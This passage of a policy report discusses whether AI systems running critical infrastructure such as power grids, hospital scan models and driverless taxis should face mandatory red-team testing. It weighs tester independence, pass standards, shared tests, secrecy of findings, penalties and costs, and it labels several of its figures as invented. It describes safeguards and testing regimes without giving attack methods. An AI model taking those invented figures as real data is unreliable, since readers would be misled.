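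*The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a November 2026 industry report by the OT Cyber Coalition, makes 18 recommendations after four roundtables with nearly 70 participants. It calls for AI security policy to give more weight to keeping physical services running. Its recommendations include strengthening basic security and using AI to defend operational technology.

State laws are also narrower than a testing mandate, and none of the three described here requires operators to red-team the AI they use. Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 requires operators of critical facilities controlled wholly or partly by AI to write a risk-management policy. California's 2025 law on advanced AI requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A Texas law gives companies a defence against some claims if they discovered the violation themselves, for example by red-teaming.

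### The case against a new mandate

Voluntary testing has advantages. A supplier may show testers more of its product if the results can't lead to a fine, and testers can change a poor method without waiting for new legislation. Europe's banks had several years of voluntary TIBER-EU tests before DORA made testing compulsory. AI testing for infrastructure is at a much earlier stage, and the Energy Department's first testbed for grid models opened only in April 2026.

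In a voluntary programme, the organisations that never ask for a test may have worse problems than those that do. The programme can also stay voluntary indefinitely, so a government that wants to follow the banks' example should set a date for deciding whether to make it compulsory.

Other proposals would rely on existing safety rules. A hospital already has to protect its patients, and a utility has to keep enough power in reserve, whatever software they use. Regulators could also close some gaps with little effort. For instance, NERC could state that a trained model counts as software under its change-control standard, which would bring model files under checks that utilities already perform.

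This approach works well for identity checks and fallback plans, which existing rules partly cover, but less well for red-teaming an operator's model, which none of those rules clearly requires. The best argument for using the existing regulators is that they know the equipment and could add red-teaming to inspections they already carry out.

### Design choices

#### Systems covered

If a rule covered all AI, regulators would waste most of their effort on chatbots and invoice software. Sledjeski's *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, a paper from the research organisation MITRE, sets out ways to decide priorities if Congress chooses to regulate. Regulators could base priorities on the degree of human control. Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish systems that act alone, those a person can override, those that need a person's approval, and those that work within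 goals and limits set by people. They would allow full automation for balancing a grid within milliseconds, when no person could react in time, but would require a person's approval for restoring service after a failure.

Staff may approve whatever the model recommends, so human control is not enough by itself. Whether a rule covers a model should also depend on what would happen if they did. The grid model would then be covered, even though an operator approves its schedule and European guidance would probably leave it out of the high-risk class.

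Companies will object that they already answer to several regulators. The provider of the scan model, for example, sends security tests to the FDA. DORA addresses this problem through mutual recognition, in which one country's authority accepts a test that another country's authority has supervised. AI regulators could do the same, provided that they accept a test only as evidence about what the testers attacked.

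#### Events that trigger a test

A three-year testing interval suits a bank's network better than an AI model that changes every month. A rule could require a short integrity check for each new version and a full red-team test only for major changes, such as accepting a new type of input or gaining permission to act without approval. Urgent security fixes could go into service first and be checked within days.

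The objection about delay is serious, because AI can also prevent harm. Delay also conflicts with federal policy. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed infrastructure providers to bring AI into their daily operations. If a 12-week test held up a driverless-taxi expansion that would replace a million miles of human driving a week, the delay would lead to about 37 more injury crashes, based on the rates in Waymo's own comparison with human drivers. That estimate assumes the cars are as safe in the new area as in the old one, which the test is partly meant to establish. A regulator could reduce the harm from delay by letting the service expand in stages during the test.

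#### Independence of the testers

The American nuclear industry once chose Wackenhut, a security company that guarded about half of the country's nuclear plants, to supply the mock attackers for force-on-force exercises. Congress's auditors questioned whether those attackers would be independent.

Janssen (2026), in *From Battlefield to Boardroom*, lists conditions that would exclude such an arrangement. The testers should not report to the person whose project they are testing or profit if it goes ahead. Managers may correct factual errors but not soften the findings, and a refusal to give the testers access counts as a finding. Janssen designed these conditions for reviews of company strategy and has not yet tried them, but they would suit a hospital red team equally well.

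Strict conditions make a shortage of testers worse. If each of the 1,673 American organisations under NERC's security standards needed a bank-style test every three years, the sector would need about 560 tests a year. That would take nearly 190 teams of three if each team completed three tests a year, and every tester would have to understand both grid control and machine learning. DORA lets banks hire less experienced testers in exceptional circumstances if they manage the extra risk, but in a sector with few qualified people the exception could easily become the norm. Testing each widely used product once would be more efficient.

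#### Pass standard

An integrity check can have a numerical threshold, such as the 1.5% limit on how far the grid model's forecasts may fall short on very cold evenings. A threshold is riskier for a red-team test, because a supplier required to show that 95% of attacks fail could choose 100 weak attacks and pass easily.

Regulators could instead set a limit on the harm. The hospital might have to show that no attack in the agreed scenarios delays an emergency scan by more than 40 minutes. It could meet that standard with a better model or with the fixed waiting limit it adopted after its red-team test.

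Critics of mandates also worry that testing will become a box-ticking exercise. DORA guards against this mainly by having testers build scenarios from fresh intelligence about each company. An AI mandate could add one scenario that the regulator chooses and the supplier has not seen. Neither measure guarantees a good test, because testers can still spend their effort on trivial faults.

#### Access to a supplier's model

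A small hospital has little power to demand access to its supplier's model. DORA allows companies that share a technology supplier to be tested together in a *pooled* test, which must include the supplier's own systems in at least one scenario. For the scan model, 30 hospitals could appoint one team to examine the model file on the supplier's premises, so that no copy would leave the building. Each hospital would still have to test its own archive and staff accounts, because these determine whether an attacker can reach the model.

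#### Secrecy of findings

A regulator that collected every red-team report would hold a list of ways to attack hospitals and power stations that an intruder could steal. Under DORA, the authority can ask for reports that leave out sensitive information, and testers must securely delete any passwords they obtain. An AI regulator could likewise receive a summary and the repair plan, and inspect the full report at the operator's office.

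Too much secrecy also makes it harder for other hospitals to learn quickly that a scan model they also use can be fooled, and for the public to judge whether the mandate works. Regulators could publish totals for each sector, including how many organisations they tested, how many serious faults remained unrepaired after a year and how many repairs passed a retest. The CBEST reviews leave out most of these figures.

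#### Penalties

Fining an operator for each weakness would encourage it to hire lenient testers. Fines make more sense for skipping a test, hiding a finding or missing a repair deadline. The Texas defence for companies that find their own violations follows the same reasoning. The regulator also needs the power to restrict a system that has a dangerous, unrepaired fault. California used such a power when it barred Waymo from freeways.

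#### Who pays

If a full test cost $300,000 (an invented figure), a utility with a million customers would pay 30 cents per customer, while a rural cooperative with 12,000 would pay $25. The test would cost almost nine times the $34,000 that FERC estimated a small utility would spend on the security rules the commission approved in March.

State commissions decide which costs many utilities can pass on to customers. PCAST (2024), a report by the US president's science advisers, recommended that CISA work with these commissions to ensure utilities can make the necessary investments. That would not help a rural hospital, which has no commission to approve higher charges and may already be losing money. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* brings AI and security specialists together with people who run water, health and emergency services, but these operators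 would still need money for testing. For the smallest operators, the options are probably public money, a shared test that the supplier pays for, or an exemption that leaves their patients or customers less protected.

### One rule, three operators

A single rule can set the same duties for every sector, but its limits and deadlines do not transfer well. Suppose a regulator adopts these six requirements, in which all the figures are invented:

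1. The rule covers any AI system whose wrong output could kill someone, or cut off an essential service to 10,000 people, before staff could correct it.
2. The operator checks each new version on secret test cases before using it.
3. Independent testers attack the system every three years and after any major change.
4. Staff rehearse working without the system once a year.
5. The operator repairs serious faults within 90 days or stops using the system.
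6. A supplier with ten or more customers pays for one shared test of its model, and each operator tests only its own connections to it.

Most of this works at a large hospital. The provider of the scan model pays for the shared test, and the hospital has enough old scans and staff for its own checks. The first requirement is harder to apply because a radiologist reads every scan, so the hospital could argue that staff always correct the model. The rule would have to specify how late a correction may come. The fifth requirement could also do harm. Radiologists in the earlier drill read far fewer scans an hour without the model, so a hospital that missed the deadline might delay more patients by removing the model than by keeping it with a 40-minute limit on emergency scans.

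A rural electricity cooperative that serves 12,000 people is just large enough to be covered, while its neighbour, which serves 9,000, is exempt even if it uses the same forecasting product. If 40 cooperatives the size of the smaller one used the product, one bad update could affect 360,000 people, and none of the operators would be covered. The threshold should count everyone who depends on the product. Many small cooperatives buy power from a larger one that does the forecasting, and in those cases the larger one should be tested.

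Sharing the test makes the cost manageable. If the supplier passed on the whole $300,000 to 40 cooperatives, each would pay $7,500, or about 63 cents for each of the 12,000 people. Staffing is harder to share, because a control room with one person on the night shift can't hold a drill unless a neighbouring utility sends someone to cover. CSET recommends this kind of mutual assistance.

The rule fits the driverless fleet worst. One company builds and runs the system, so testers can get access easily, but the company would be choosing the secret test cases for its own product, so an outside body would have to hold them. The annual drill makes little sense as written because the taxis have no manual mode. A useful drill would measure how quickly the company could stop the service and clear stranded cars from the path of an ambulance. Ninety days is far too long to leave cars driving into closed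 freeway lanes, so the rule would need to immediately limit where the cars may go until a repair has passed its test.
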